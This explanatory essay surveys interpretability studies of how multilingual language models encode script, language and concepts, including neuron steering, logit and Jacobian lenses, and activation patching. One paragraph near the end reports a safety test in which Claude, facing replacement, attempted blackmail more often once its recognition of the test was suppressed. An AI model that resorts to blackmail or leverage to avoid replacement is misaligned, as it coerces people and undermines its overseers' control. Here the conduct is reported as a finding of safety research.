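Steering experiments make a more specific prediction, which is that changing the right neurons will make the model write in another language. Gurgurov and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B six simple questions, such as "How are you today?" and "Where are you from?", in each of their 21 languages. They set the neurons of the question's language to zero or slightly below, and to each neuron of the target language they added its average value for that language:

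new value = old value + average value in the target language

The model answered in the target language 55.4% of the time. When the researchers only added the target language and left the question's language alone, it did so 43.3% of the time. In one successful case, the model answered the German question "Wie geht es dir heute?" in Japanese with 今日は元気です ("I'm well today"). Steering worked best for languages that are common in training data, such as Chinese, Korean and German. The test used only six questions and measured the language of the answers, not their quality.

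They also switched off neurons without setting a target language. When they switched off the model's English neurons, it still answered most of 70 English questions in English, and a few in Spanish, French or Russian. With the French neurons off as well, the answers that changed language were mainly in Russian. Some answers were still in English, Spanish or French even with the neurons for all three languages off, so either other parts of the model also help determine the output language, or the method missed some of the neurons.

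*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* reports experiments that switched a model's output from English to each of six other languages and back, using different sets of English neurons. The results differed sharply between the two directions. The table shows how often the output was in the intended language.

| English neurons changed | Into English | Out of English |
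|---|---|---|
| 61 chosen by entropy | 97% | 1% |
| 68 with a positive average on English | 96% | 15% |
| 68 with a negative average on English | 43% | 76% |

Changing one set of neurons works well for switching a model into English, and changing a different set works well for switching it out. If a single set represented "this text is in English", we would expect changing it to work in both directions. These neurons therefore seem to control the output language more than they record the language of what the model has read.

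Steering is therefore good evidence that models represent the language they are about to write, but weak evidence that they represent the language of a token already in the text, because the neurons might encode only a goal of writing French. The neurons are near the end of the model, where it chooses its next token, which fits that interpretation.

If the neurons do more than choose the output language, changing them should also affect other tasks. Gurgurov and colleagues found that activating a language's neurons usually improved translation into it and often helped with answering questions in it. But results in Hindi and Urdu improved when they activated the neurons of nearly any language, so at least some of the gains depended little on which language's neurons were activated.

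### Hindi in Latin letters

In ordinary text, a neuron that responds to Hindi could simply be responding to Devanagari, the script in which people usually write Hindi. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, separated the two by converting text into Latin letters. They did this for nine languages, including Hindi, Russian, Chinese and Korean, and used the entropy method to find neurons for each language in each script. They then measured how much the two sets had in common:

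overlap = number of neurons in both sets / number of neurons in either set

A neuron that tracked the Hindi language should be in both the set for Hindi in its native script and the set for Hindi in Latin letters. But the overlap between the sets was typically below 0.3, averaging about 0.11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.25 in Llama-3-8B. The overlap with the neurons for English was close to zero, so the models weren't treating Hindi in Latin letters as English either. Even removing the accent marks from the Latin version changed a large part of its set.

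For comparison, Verma and colleagues shuffled the words within each sentence without changing the script. The overlap was about 0.60, and it often exceeded 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese, Japanese and Thai. They conclude that the units depend mainly on the surface form of text, especially its script, and hardly at all on grammar. The shuffling result supports only the part about grammar, because shuffled French is still obviously French, and a neuron that represented the language itself should respond to it too.

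The overlap may be low because the models couldn't understand the converted text. Verma and colleagues tested this by having the models translate it into English and scoring how closely each translation matched a human one in meaning.

| Language | Model | Usual script | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| Hindi | Llama-3-8B | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Russian | Llama-3-8B | 0.75 | 0.67 |
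| Japanese | Llama-3-8B | 0.67 | 0.14 |

Poor understanding can't explain much for Russian in the larger model, but it could explain a great deal for Hindi in the smaller model, which provides most of the results in the paper's main text. The model's Hindi neurons may have been inactive because it hadn't recognised the text as Hindi. A program converted the text, and it may also spell words differently from people who write Hindi in Latin letters.

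### Whether the selection lowers the overlap

Verma and colleagues selected neurons separately for each script, and this could itself make the overlap lower. The entropy of a Hindi neuron depends on how it responds to every other language in the comparison, and they converted the other languages to Latin letters as well. Imagine a neuron that responds to Hindi in exactly the same way in both scripts:

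| Text | Hindi | Russian | English | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual scripts | 30% | 1% | 1% | 0.28 |
| Latin letters | 30% | 15% | 1% | 0.73 |

The neuron is active on 30% of Hindi tokens in either script. But Russian in Latin letters also activates it, perhaps because the two languages share some fragments when both are written that way. This raises the neuron's entropy, so it may no longer be among the lowest 1%, and it would then be counted as responding to Hindi only in Devanagari. A strict cutoff can have a similar effect even if the neuron's response to other languages stays the same, because a neuron just inside the limit in one run can fall just outside it in the next.

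The shuffling experiment also selected neurons twice, so its overlap of 0.60 gives a rough idea of how unstable the selection is. The overlap for Latin letters is probably better compared with 0.60 than with 1. The measure also makes the sets look more separate than they are. If each set has 100 neurons, they share 75 at an overlap of 0.60, 40 at 0.25, and 20 at 0.11. Changing the script still makes a large difference, but in the 8-billion-parameter model the sets are not close to disjoint.

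Shuffling isn't a complete control, because it leaves the languages' vocabularies as distinct as before, while converting everything to Latin letters makes the languages look more alike. A more direct test would be to select the Hindi neurons from Devanagari text, then measure how often those same neurons are active when the sentences are in Latin letters.

The near-zero overlap with English may also reflect the sizes of the sets. Two sets of very different sizes can't overlap much on this measure, even if one contains the other. Gurgurov and colleagues found 61 English and 781 Hindi neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, so the highest possible overlap there would be 61/781, or 0.08. If the sets in Verma and colleagues' models were similarly unequal, a value near zero would be weak evidence about whether those models treat Hindi in Latin letters as English.

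### What the script neurons do

For each language, Verma and colleagues also switched off (set to zero) the neurons that the method had selected both before and after shuffling. In Hindi, this multiplied the model's perplexity by 2.8 in Llama-3.2-1B and by 4.3 in Llama-3-8B, while switching off random neurons had almost no effect. The smaller model also began mixing scripts inside words, which it didn't do when random neurons were switched off. For example, it started the Hindi word for "tenants", *kirayedaron*, in Devanagari, continued it with the Latin letters *edar*, and finished it in Devanagari.

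This is the clearest sign that some of these neurons affect which script the model uses. The model still produced the right word, with the right sounds, but in the wrong alphabet. Other passages switched completely to English, so the same set of neurons probably also affects the choice of language.

The results for neurons that respond to Hindi in both scripts are less consistent. Verma and colleagues say in their summary that text generation depends most on units that don't vary with surface changes, which fits the shuffling experiment. But when they replaced the values of the neurons shared by both scripts with averages from English text, perplexity on Hindi rose by only 5 or 6% in the two Llama models. Doing the same to neurons identified only for Devanagari had a far larger effect, though in opposite directions. Perplexity fell by two thirds in the smaller model, which often switched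 to English, and rose to nearly eight times its original level in the larger one. In Gemma-2-2B, changing the shared neurons more than doubled perplexity. The Llama results therefore suggest that script-bound neurons matter more, as Verma and colleagues conclude in their appendix, but the Gemma result doesn't clearly agree.

The shared neurons seem to carry information about language beyond script. Probes predicted a language's family, grammar and sound system better from these neurons than from neurons tied to one script. The probes were tested on so few languages that this is suggestive at most, but it is what we would expect if some neurons responded to Hindi itself, not just to its script.

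### Spanish, Portuguese and averaged sentences

Comparing languages that share a script is another way to separate script from language. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, studied Spanish and Portuguese, with French for comparison, in Llama 3.2 1B. They took 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in all three languages, and averaged the token vectors in each sentence to get a sentence vector. They then averaged the sentence vectors for each language to get a centre for that language.

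In layers 1, 8 and 16 of the 16-layer model, 98 to 99% of sentences were nearest to the centre of their own language, compared with 33% expected by chance. Martins and Dunn conclude that information about which language a sentence is in is present throughout the model, contrary to earlier claims that the middle layers are neutral between languages.

The result shows that the information is present, but not that the model has identified the language. A Spanish sentence usually contains *el*, *y* or *los*, and a Portuguese one *o*, *e* or *os*. Each token starts with its own embedding, so an average over the sentence would probably reveal its language even if the model had never combined the tokens. The separation is already almost perfect in layer 1, which fits this explanation.

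In a second experiment, Martins and Dunn trained a classifier to recognise about 200 languages from the same kind of average. Its F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was highest in the first layer, at 0.91, and about 0.88 in most later layers. Thai, the only language in the data written in Thai script, scored 0.99 or 1.00 in every layer. Hindi scored only 0.74 to 0.77, because the classifier confused it with other languages written in Devanagari. Token identity and script would produce this pattern even if the model had no separate representation of language.

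Martins and Dunn also say that language, not content, is the main factor organising the vectors. Their measure doesn't test that, because the centre of a language averages over 400,000 sentences, which largely cancels out differences in content. Comparing language with content would require checking whether a Spanish sentence is closer to its own Portuguese translation or to an unrelated Spanish sentence.

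### Sentences that could be either language

Tokens alone can't identify the language of a sentence that is valid in both Spanish and Portuguese. Martins and Dunn therefore collected 70 such sentences, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week"), and had native speakers of each language confirm them. They then measured which language's centre each sentence was closest to.

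| Layer | Portuguese | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 15% | 0% |
| 4 | 17% | 83% | 0% |
| 8 | 77% | 23% | 0% |
| 11 | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| 15 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 0% | 32% | 68% |

Martins and Dunn interpret this as a drift towards Spanish, which they take to be a default when the words don't settle the language. In most layers from the fourth to the fourteenth, the sentences were nearest to Spanish. But they were mostly nearest to Portuguese again in layer 8, and to French in the last two layers, though none of them could be French. In layer 15, even sentences with a clearly Spanish or Portuguese introduction were all nearest to French. The centres come from parliamentary speeches, and in the last layers they seem to be a poor guide to the language of short news sentences.

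Some of the sentences are also less ambiguous than they should be. Of the paper's seven examples, one contains the Portuguese spelling *humanitária* (Spanish *humanitaria*) and another contains the Portuguese verb form *continua* (Spanish *continúa*). If the model leans towards Spanish despite these spellings, the lean may be stronger than it appears, but a model that knew each language's spelling exactly would not lean towards Spanish on those sentences.

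In the most informative experiment, Martins and Dunn placed a sentence that was clearly Spanish, Portuguese or French before each ambiguous one, then averaged only the vectors of the ambiguous sentence. Its tokens were the same each time, so any change had to come from the earlier sentence, through attention. The vectors moved towards the language of that earlier sentence. They moved further for Portuguese than for Spanish, as expected if they had started closer to Spanish.

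Token identity can't explain this, so the vectors must carry some information about the passage. But the largest movement was towards French. "Este documento será publicado" doesn't become French when it follows "Il n'y a aucune issue" ("There is no way out"), so a vector that represented the language of each word should stay where it was, or even move away from French because of the contrast. The movement towards French makes more sense if the vectors represent the language of the passage, or the language the model predicts will come next.

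The printed examples use only one introductory sentence per language, and the Portuguese one ("I informed him about this yesterday") differs in meaning from the other two. Some of the difference between Spanish and Portuguese could therefore come from what that sentence says rather than from its language. Using many introductions with matching meanings would remove the doubt.

### How far the evidence goes for a single token

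On the ladder of tests from variation to range, the evidence reaches different levels for different properties.

| Property | Best evidence | Highest test reached |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Switching off certain neurons makes the model mix alphabets within words | Intervention |
| Language of the passage | The same sentence has different vectors after different languages | Reading |
| Language to write next | Changing certain neurons changes the language of the reply | Intervention |
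| Language of a single word | The model continues a French phrase in French | Variation |

The interventions on script changed what the model wrote, so they don't show how it represents the script of text it is reading. Switching off language neurons does damage reading comprehension, but a worse score is too general a change to pass the intervention test for the language of the passage. A model that mistook Portuguese for Spanish should make the mistakes of someone reading Portuguese as Spanish. For example, it might take *polvo*, Portuguese for "octopus", to mean "dust", its meaning in Spanish.

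For a single word, these studies show little more than variation, because the entropy method averages over all the tokens in a language, and Martins and Dunn average over all the tokens in a sentence. Either average would look much the same if the model represented only the language of the passage. Testing whether a model knows a single word's language requires a word whose language differs from that of its surroundings, such as *chat* in "The French word for 'cat' is *chat*".

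Activation patching with *chat* or *pain* would still not separate language from meaning, because each word means different things in French and English. The word *importante* avoids this problem, since it has the same spelling and meaning in Spanish and Portuguese but is pronounced differently. An experimenter could put it in an English sentence that quotes either a Spanish or a Portuguese speaker, copy the vector at *importante* from one version to the other, and ask the model in English how to pronounce the word. If the answer changed to the other pronunciation while the model continued to write in English, the vector would represent the word's language separately from its meaning, its script, the passage and the language of the reply.

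## Whether decoding inner states into words shows what a model thinks in

The logit lens can only output a ranking of vocabulary entries. It would return words and word fragments even for a vector that encoded the position of a chess piece or the space left on a line of text. Reading "flower" from a middle layer therefore doesn't show that the model thinks in tokens.

The lens can miss much of what a vector contains, as a toy example shows. Suppose a model's vectors have only three numbers. The unembedding uses the direction (1, 0, 0) to score "flower" and (0.6, 0.8, 0) to score 花, the Chinese word for flower. An inner vector of (2, 0.5, 9) then scores 2 for "flower" and 1.6 for 花, so the lens ranks the English word first. The 9 is by far the largest number in the vector but affects neither score. A later layer might still use it to make the model write in Chinese.

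A lens reading can still be informative. Llama 2 has 32,000 vocabulary entries, and a vector that favoured none of them would spread probability evenly over them, giving an entropy of log₂ 32,000, or about 15 bits. If nearly all the probability falls on "flower" instead, the vector favours that word over the others. But the reading doesn't show what the rest of the vector does. This matters for the popular claim that multilingual models think in English, since much of the evidence for it comes from such readings.

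### From *fleur* to 花 by way of "flower"

In the best-known experiment, from *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by *fleur* ("flower") and an opening quotation mark. The model correctly continued with 花. But when the researchers applied the logit lens to the last position, the middle layers decoded to the English word "flower", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

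English made up about 90% of Llama 2's training text and Chinese 0.13%. To compare the two languages fairly, Wendler and colleagues chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations. In the largest, 80-layer version of the model, the vectors went through three phases.

| Layers | Entropy of the reading | Language favoured | Token energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | neither | about 20% |
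| 41–70 | 1 to 2 bits | English | about 20% |
| 71–80 | low | Chinese | rises to 30% |

Token energy is the researchers' measure of how much of a vector bears on the scores for words at all:

token energy² = average cos²(vector, token) / average cos²(token, token)

Here "token" means a token's direction in the unembedding. A typical token would have an energy of 100%. If a middle-layer vector has an energy of 20%, its average squared cosine with the tokens is only 0.2², or 4%, of the average among the tokens themselves. So most of the vector is like the 9 in the toy example, and the logit lens can't detect it.

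English also came first when the task was to fill a gap in a Chinese sentence, which involves no translation. So the middle layers don't decode to English merely because the task is translation.

### English words or shared concepts

One explanation is that Llama 2 translates *fleur* into English, works with the English word, and translates the result into Chinese. Wendler and colleagues prefer another, in which the middle layers represent the concept of a flower in a form that belongs to no language. This concept lies closer to "flower" than to 花 because the model learned mostly from English, and only the last layers turn it into a word in the output language.

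The lens would rank "flower" first under either explanation, so the ranking doesn't show which is right. The low token energy is evidence for the second, since an English word would account for only a small part of the vector. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a vector could contain an English word together with a lot of information about the context.

A better test would use a distinction that English words don't make. Spanish *tú* and German *du* are both informal words for "you", while *usted* and *Sie* are formal. A model translating from Spanish to German that replaced *tú* with "you" and kept nothing else would have to guess between *du* and *Sie*.

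The tokenizer also affects the lens's results. When Llama 2 only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probability of Chinese rose at least as early as that of English. When it repeated words in other languages, the probability of English usually rose first. All the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the detour through English is shorter if the vocabulary has tokens for a language's own words. Some of the apparent preference for English may therefore reflect which words the vocabulary contains.

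The same inner vector could also decode to English with one lens and to Chinese with another. The tuned lens, for example, trains an adjustment for each layer so that the layer's reading matches the model's final prediction. Wendler and colleagues avoided it because it would learn to turn "flower" into 花, hiding what they wanted to measure.

### English in longer texts

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, looked at whole sentences. When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat sailing smoothly on the water, for example, its middle layers decoded to the English words "water", "lake" and "sun" before it wrote *eau*, *lac* and *soleil*. They didn't decode to English equivalents before it wrote *du* and *le*.

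Each of four models wrote 720 sentences, and a word counted as routed through English if its English equivalent appeared among the decoded tokens. Mandarin gives the clearest comparison because its words are never spelled like English ones, whereas a decoded *water* could be English or Dutch.

| Model | Mandarin words routed through English |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 71% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 69% |
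| Llama-3.1-70B | 55% |
| Aya-23-35B | 41% |

Schut and colleagues suggest that models rely less on English when they are larger or trained on more languages. Aya, trained on 23 languages, fits the second suggestion. Size can't be the whole explanation, since Aya has the lowest figure but half as many parameters as Llama.

In Llama and Aya, nouns and verbs often passed through English, but prepositions and articles rarely did. One possible reason is that English lacks the information needed to choose them. To choose between *le* and *la*, a model needs the gender of the French noun, which "the" doesn't indicate. Even if the lens is accurate, "thinks in English" describes only part of how these models write a French sentence.

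Schut and colleagues also tried to change what the models wrote about, which tests more than a lens reading does. They built a steering vector for a topic by subtracting the model's vectors for contrasting texts:

steering vector = vector for "love" − vector for "hate"

Adding this vector while the model writes should make love a more likely topic. Schut and colleagues tested 72 target words in five languages, and counted an attempt as successful if the sentence contained the target word and the text stayed coherent. Steering vectors built from English sentences worked best, even better than those built from sentences in the language the model was writing. They argue that if the models used the same concepts for every language, vectors from all languages should work equally well.

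That doesn't follow if some vectors are better measurements than others. A model trained mainly on English probably represents English sentences more accurately. The English vector could then be the best measurement of a concept that all the languages share.

Another of their experiments fits well with the idea that models use concepts shared across languages. They mixed a model's vectors for "capital of Canada" and its Dutch equivalent, *hoofdstad van Canada*, in different proportions. The models answered the mixtures about as accurately as the unmixed questions, and the answers differed mainly in their language. The models tended to answer in English, which is evidence of a bias towards English but not evidence that they go through an English word to reach the answer.

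Not all language models show this preference for English. According to Schut and colleagues, Zhong and colleagues found in 2024 that the middle layers of two other models centre on Japanese. One was Swallow, which had extra training on Japanese, and the other was trained on Japanese and English from the start. The language seen through the lens seems to depend on the training text. That would be expected if concepts lie closest to the words a model has seen most often, but also if a model translates everything into its strongest language.

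### Moving a concept without its language

Activation patching avoids the lens's bias because it relies on what the model writes, not on a translation of its inner vectors into tokens. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) used two translation prompts with Llama 2 7B. The first asked the model to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and the second to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. The researchers copied the vector at the last position of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time.

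| Layer of the copied vector | What the model then wrote |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬, Chinese for "lemon" |
| 12–16 | *limone*, Italian for "lemon" |
| 17–31 | *libro*, Italian for "book" |

In the middle row, the language has changed but the concept hasn't. The model therefore determines the output language at the last position before information about the concept reaches that position. The results, averaged over 200 pairs of prompts, add to the evidence that models represent the language they are about to write.

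The middle row doesn't show whether a concept has the same form in every input language. To test that, Dumas and colleagues took the vectors for one concept from German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian prompts and averaged them. If each vector is the sum of a shared concept and a language, the average keeps the concept intact:

average vector = concept + average of the five languages

If the model instead had a separate concept of a book for each language, the average should be unusable. The researchers put the average in place of the word to be translated in a French-to-Chinese prompt. The model gave the right Chinese word, with a higher probability than when they used a vector from a single language. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages didn't produce this improvement, so the gain came from combining languages.

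The model could also write definitions from an averaged vector that were about as good as those it gave when asked directly. Averaging over languages improved translation in six other models, including Llama 2 70B and the multilingual Aya 23 8B. Dumas and colleagues tested simple concepts, such as books and lemons, but didn't test concepts tied to one language, like the German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods.

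Their result counts against separate concepts for each language, but it doesn't rule out translation through English. If the model turned all five words into "book", the five vectors would also agree, and their average would work just as well. The result also weakens Schut and colleagues' steering argument, because it suggests that a vector from a single language is a noisy measurement of something shared.

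The Anthropic study that found the planned rhyme "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku also examined how the model gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The same features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, while other features tracked the language of the question. The researchers could separately change the word, the relation between the words and the language of the answer, and they found signs that English was the model's default. Because the features come from learned directions, not from the vocabulary, the finding doesn't depend on a lens that can output only tokens.

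### How the Jacobian lens works

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which describes the Jacobian lens, a method for identifying what an inner vector tends to make the model say, either now or later. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here, it records how much each number in the model's final vectors changes in response to a slight change in each number in an earlier vector.

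For each layer, the researchers computed these tables for 1,000 prompts similar to training text. They included the effect at the vector's own position and at every later position, and averaged everything into a single matrix:

J = average of ∂(final vector at position t′) / ∂(inner vector at position t), for all t′ ≥ t

To read an inner vector h, the lens uses J in place of all the remaining layers and then applies the model's usual output step, in which W is the unembedding matrix:

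lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

If J left every vector unchanged, the Jacobian lens would be the same as the ordinary logit lens. The two lenses agree closely in the last layers, but in earlier layers the Jacobian lens gives readable results where the logit lens often doesn't.

The formula also yields one direction for each vocabulary entry. Each entry has a vector u in the unembedding, and multiplying it by the transpose of J gives a direction in the earlier layer:

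v = Jᵀu

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), which uses the lens to compare language and vision models, explains that a small move of the inner vector along v raises that token's average score more than an equally small move in any other direction.

The average matters because an inner state can have very different effects in different texts. In a question about how many legs a web-spinning animal has, a state for spiders makes "8" more likely. In a text about poison, it might make "venom" more likely. Neither effect occurs in every context, but the state may make "spider" more likely wherever the word could come up.

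Averaging also determines what the lens can find. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) argues that the lens favours directions whose effects are similar across contexts and either grow from layer to layer or last over many tokens. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that the effects are strongest at a vector's own position and at certain other positions. It proposes using only the strongest pairs of positions, arguing that the rest mostly add noise. A state could be important to a model but barely show up in the average if its effect on words varies completely from one text to the next.

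The lens works better in some layers than others. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the readings were noisy and mostly meaningless in roughly the first third of the layers. Between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth, the readings were concepts related to the task, and in the last layers they switched to the next token. Anthropic's researchers don't know whether the early layers lack such concepts or the lens can't detect them. The lens therefore adds little evidence about the early layers, where smaller models assemble words from their pieces.

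### Exchanging a spider for an ant

The readings alone have the same weakness as those of the logit lens, since they too consist of vocabulary entries. The more important experiments exchange one lens direction for another and measure whether the model's reasoning changes. The researchers first work out how strongly each of the two directions is present in a vector. If the strengths are a and b, exchanging them gives

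new vector = old vector + (a − b) × (v₂ − v₁)

If "spider" has a strength of 5 and "ant" a strength of 1, the change adds four times the "ant" direction and subtracts four times the "spider" direction. The rest of the vector stays the same.

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 8. The word *spider* appeared in the lens readings of the middle layers, though it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed to 6. On 50 questions that required a similar unspoken intermediate step, swapping the concept produced the answer that fitted the new one in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

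Swapping the animals took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping the numbers, as one would expect if the model works out the animal first and uses it to find the number. If the "spider" direction simply contained some of the direction for 8, both swaps should have taken effect in the same layers.

Other directions might have worked equally well. To check this, the researchers measured a concept's vector without the lens, by averaging the model's activity over prompts that involved the concept. They then split the vector into a part made from a few lens directions and a remainder, and swapped each part separately. They did this for questions with an intermediate step and for a task in which the model had to think of, say, a sport and then name it.

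| What the researchers exchanged | New item among the top five answers when naming a thought | Answer to a two-step question changed to match |
|---|---|---|
| Lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| Part of the measured vector made from lens directions | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of the measured vector | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the lens directions held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The part made from lens directions accounted for only 6 or 7% of the variance of the vectors in the naming task and about 10 to 15% in the two-step questions, yet it produced most of their effect. The last row suggests that the remainder worked mainly by changing the lens directions in later layers. This comparison is the best evidence that the word-like directions are more than convenient labels for the researchers.

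Claude can also use the same direction to answer different questions. Swapping the direction for "France" with the one for "China" changed the capital, language and continent that Claude named. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps usually failed when the original concept's direction was only weakly present, especially for number words. Claude may work with small numbers in some other form, or in directions that don't match their tokens.

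When asked in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), Claude answered 大 ("big"), and its middle layers decoded to "big" and "bigger" as well as the Chinese answer. Replacing the directions labeled "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to 长 ("long"), so directions with English labels helped determine a Chinese word.

The label could still come from how the lens is computed. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 prompts used to compute it are in English and 100 are in Chinese, and a single inner state for bigness makes Claude say "big" in English and 大 in Chinese. If the effect is equally strong in both languages, the average effect on "big" will be nine times as large as the effect on 大. The lens would then label the state "big" even though the state isn't specific to English. Computing the lens from Chinese prompts alone would test this, because the label should change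 to 大 if the state is a shared concept and stay "big" if it represents the English word.

### Suppressing the directions

If Claude relies on these directions to reason, removing them should damage its reasoning more than its other abilities. At each position, the researchers removed the ten most active lens directions in a range of layers, excluding those for tokens the model was likely to write next. With the widest range of layers, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on the two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to almost zero. Its translations, summaries and sonnets became much worse than those of Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. But its scores for classifying sentiment, answering multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage barely changed.

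Claude's performance on school mathematics problems dropped much less when it could write out its reasoning first. The written steps may have replaced some intermediate results that it would otherwise have kept in these directions, which is further evidence that models sometimes use the steps they write.

Suppressing a few chosen directions can also have a specific effect. In one safety test, Claude reads emails that reveal a plan to replace it and material it could use for blackmail. When the researchers removed the directions for *fake*, *fictional*, *scenario* and similar tokens, the share of runs in which Claude wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13. Claude still refused in most runs, but its recognition that the scenario was artificial evidently contributed to its behaviour.

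### Work that bypasses the words

Other experiments in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* show that Claude can use the same information in more than one form. The researchers gave Claude passages in a language such as Spanish, without naming the language, and then swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the vectors at the question that followed. Claude then said the passage was in French. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Its word for "hello" changed from *Hola* to *Bonjour*, and its answer for the old currency changed from the peseta to the franc. Across eight passages, nearly every answer of this kind changed.

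This is stronger evidence than the Spanish and Portuguese sentence averages. One change altered both the report and several inferences from it. So, at least in Sonnet 4.5, the representation of a passage's language passes the range test, though it doesn't represent the language of a single word.

However, when Claude had to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. It also still detected when the researchers had inserted a French sentence. The researchers conclude that Claude doesn't use the "Spanish" direction for these more automatic tasks. But they changed only the vectors at the question, so Claude could still have obtained the original language from the vectors at the passage.

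A similar experiment on line lengths avoids that problem because it changed the vectors at every position. When Claude continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in roughly the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens readings. Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties made no difference to the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S.

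Claude can therefore use information about line length without the word-like directions, and it converts that information into those directions when a question requires it. A lens limited to number words would probably also have missed the running character count that Claude 3.5 Haiku used to break its lines.

### What the labels leave out

A model's vocabulary usually has more entries than its vectors have numbers, so with enough lens directions one could rebuild almost any vector. It would then be trivial to claim that a vector consists of word-like parts. The researchers therefore allow only a few directions at a time, usually no more than 25, and call the vectors one can build this way the J-space. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in Claude's inner vectors, and most of the features found by sparse autoencoders lie outside it. This small share can still matter greatly,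 as the exchanges show, but a list of the most active words is far from a complete description of a vector.

Several words in the lens's output can also reflect a single thought. When Claude had read only "shark" in a list of animals, the lens also showed "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". After eight animals, the readings were full of animal names, including some that came later in the list. Claude was probably representing a category, such as sea creatures or animals in general, which the lens could express only as several words. This counts against the internal-unit claim, which requires each state to correspond to one token.

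The token that names a direction is also different from what the direction represents. The "spider" direction determined how many legs Claude said the animal had, so in that question it represented the animal rather than a fact about the word, such as its number of letters.

The basic lens also has no direction for a concept whose name takes several tokens. It shows "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, as the separate words "prompt" and "injection", and a reader has to recognise that they belong together. Anthropic has extended the method to derive directions for words and phrases of more than one token, though its researchers expect that others can improve on it. "Prompt injection" could then have its own direction. That would correct the most obvious bias towards single tokens, but the lens would still describe inner states only with words and phrases.

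Even a perfect list of phrases would leave out how the concepts fit together. A reading that lists "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show whether the model represents that spiders have eight legs or represents the question of whether they do. Chalmers's objection to looking only for a system's concepts also applies here.

The model's own directions also seem to differ slightly from those of single tokens. In the middle layers, MLPs amplified lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. But in the earliest of these layers, they amplified the sparse features most closely aligned with the J-space even more. Anthropic's researchers take this as evidence that the lens only approximates the directions the model uses.

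Most of the published tests are on Claude models, whose weights outsiders can't examine, though lens readings are available for some open models. Later papers on the lens mainly explain, refine or apply it. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* and *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, for example, don't repeat the swaps of "spider" for "ant". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes the lens as useful for both reading a model's states and changing its behaviour, but lists the lens's focus on single tokens as a limitation.

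Anthropic's researchers suggest that word-like directions might have a special role in language models because a model that can act only by writing words may work more easily with intermediate results in a form close to words. They predict that models able to generate images could also develop a visual form for such results. The present lens couldn't detect that form directly, because it measures only how an inner state affects the scores of words. Testing the prediction would require a lens that also measures effects on the images a model produces.
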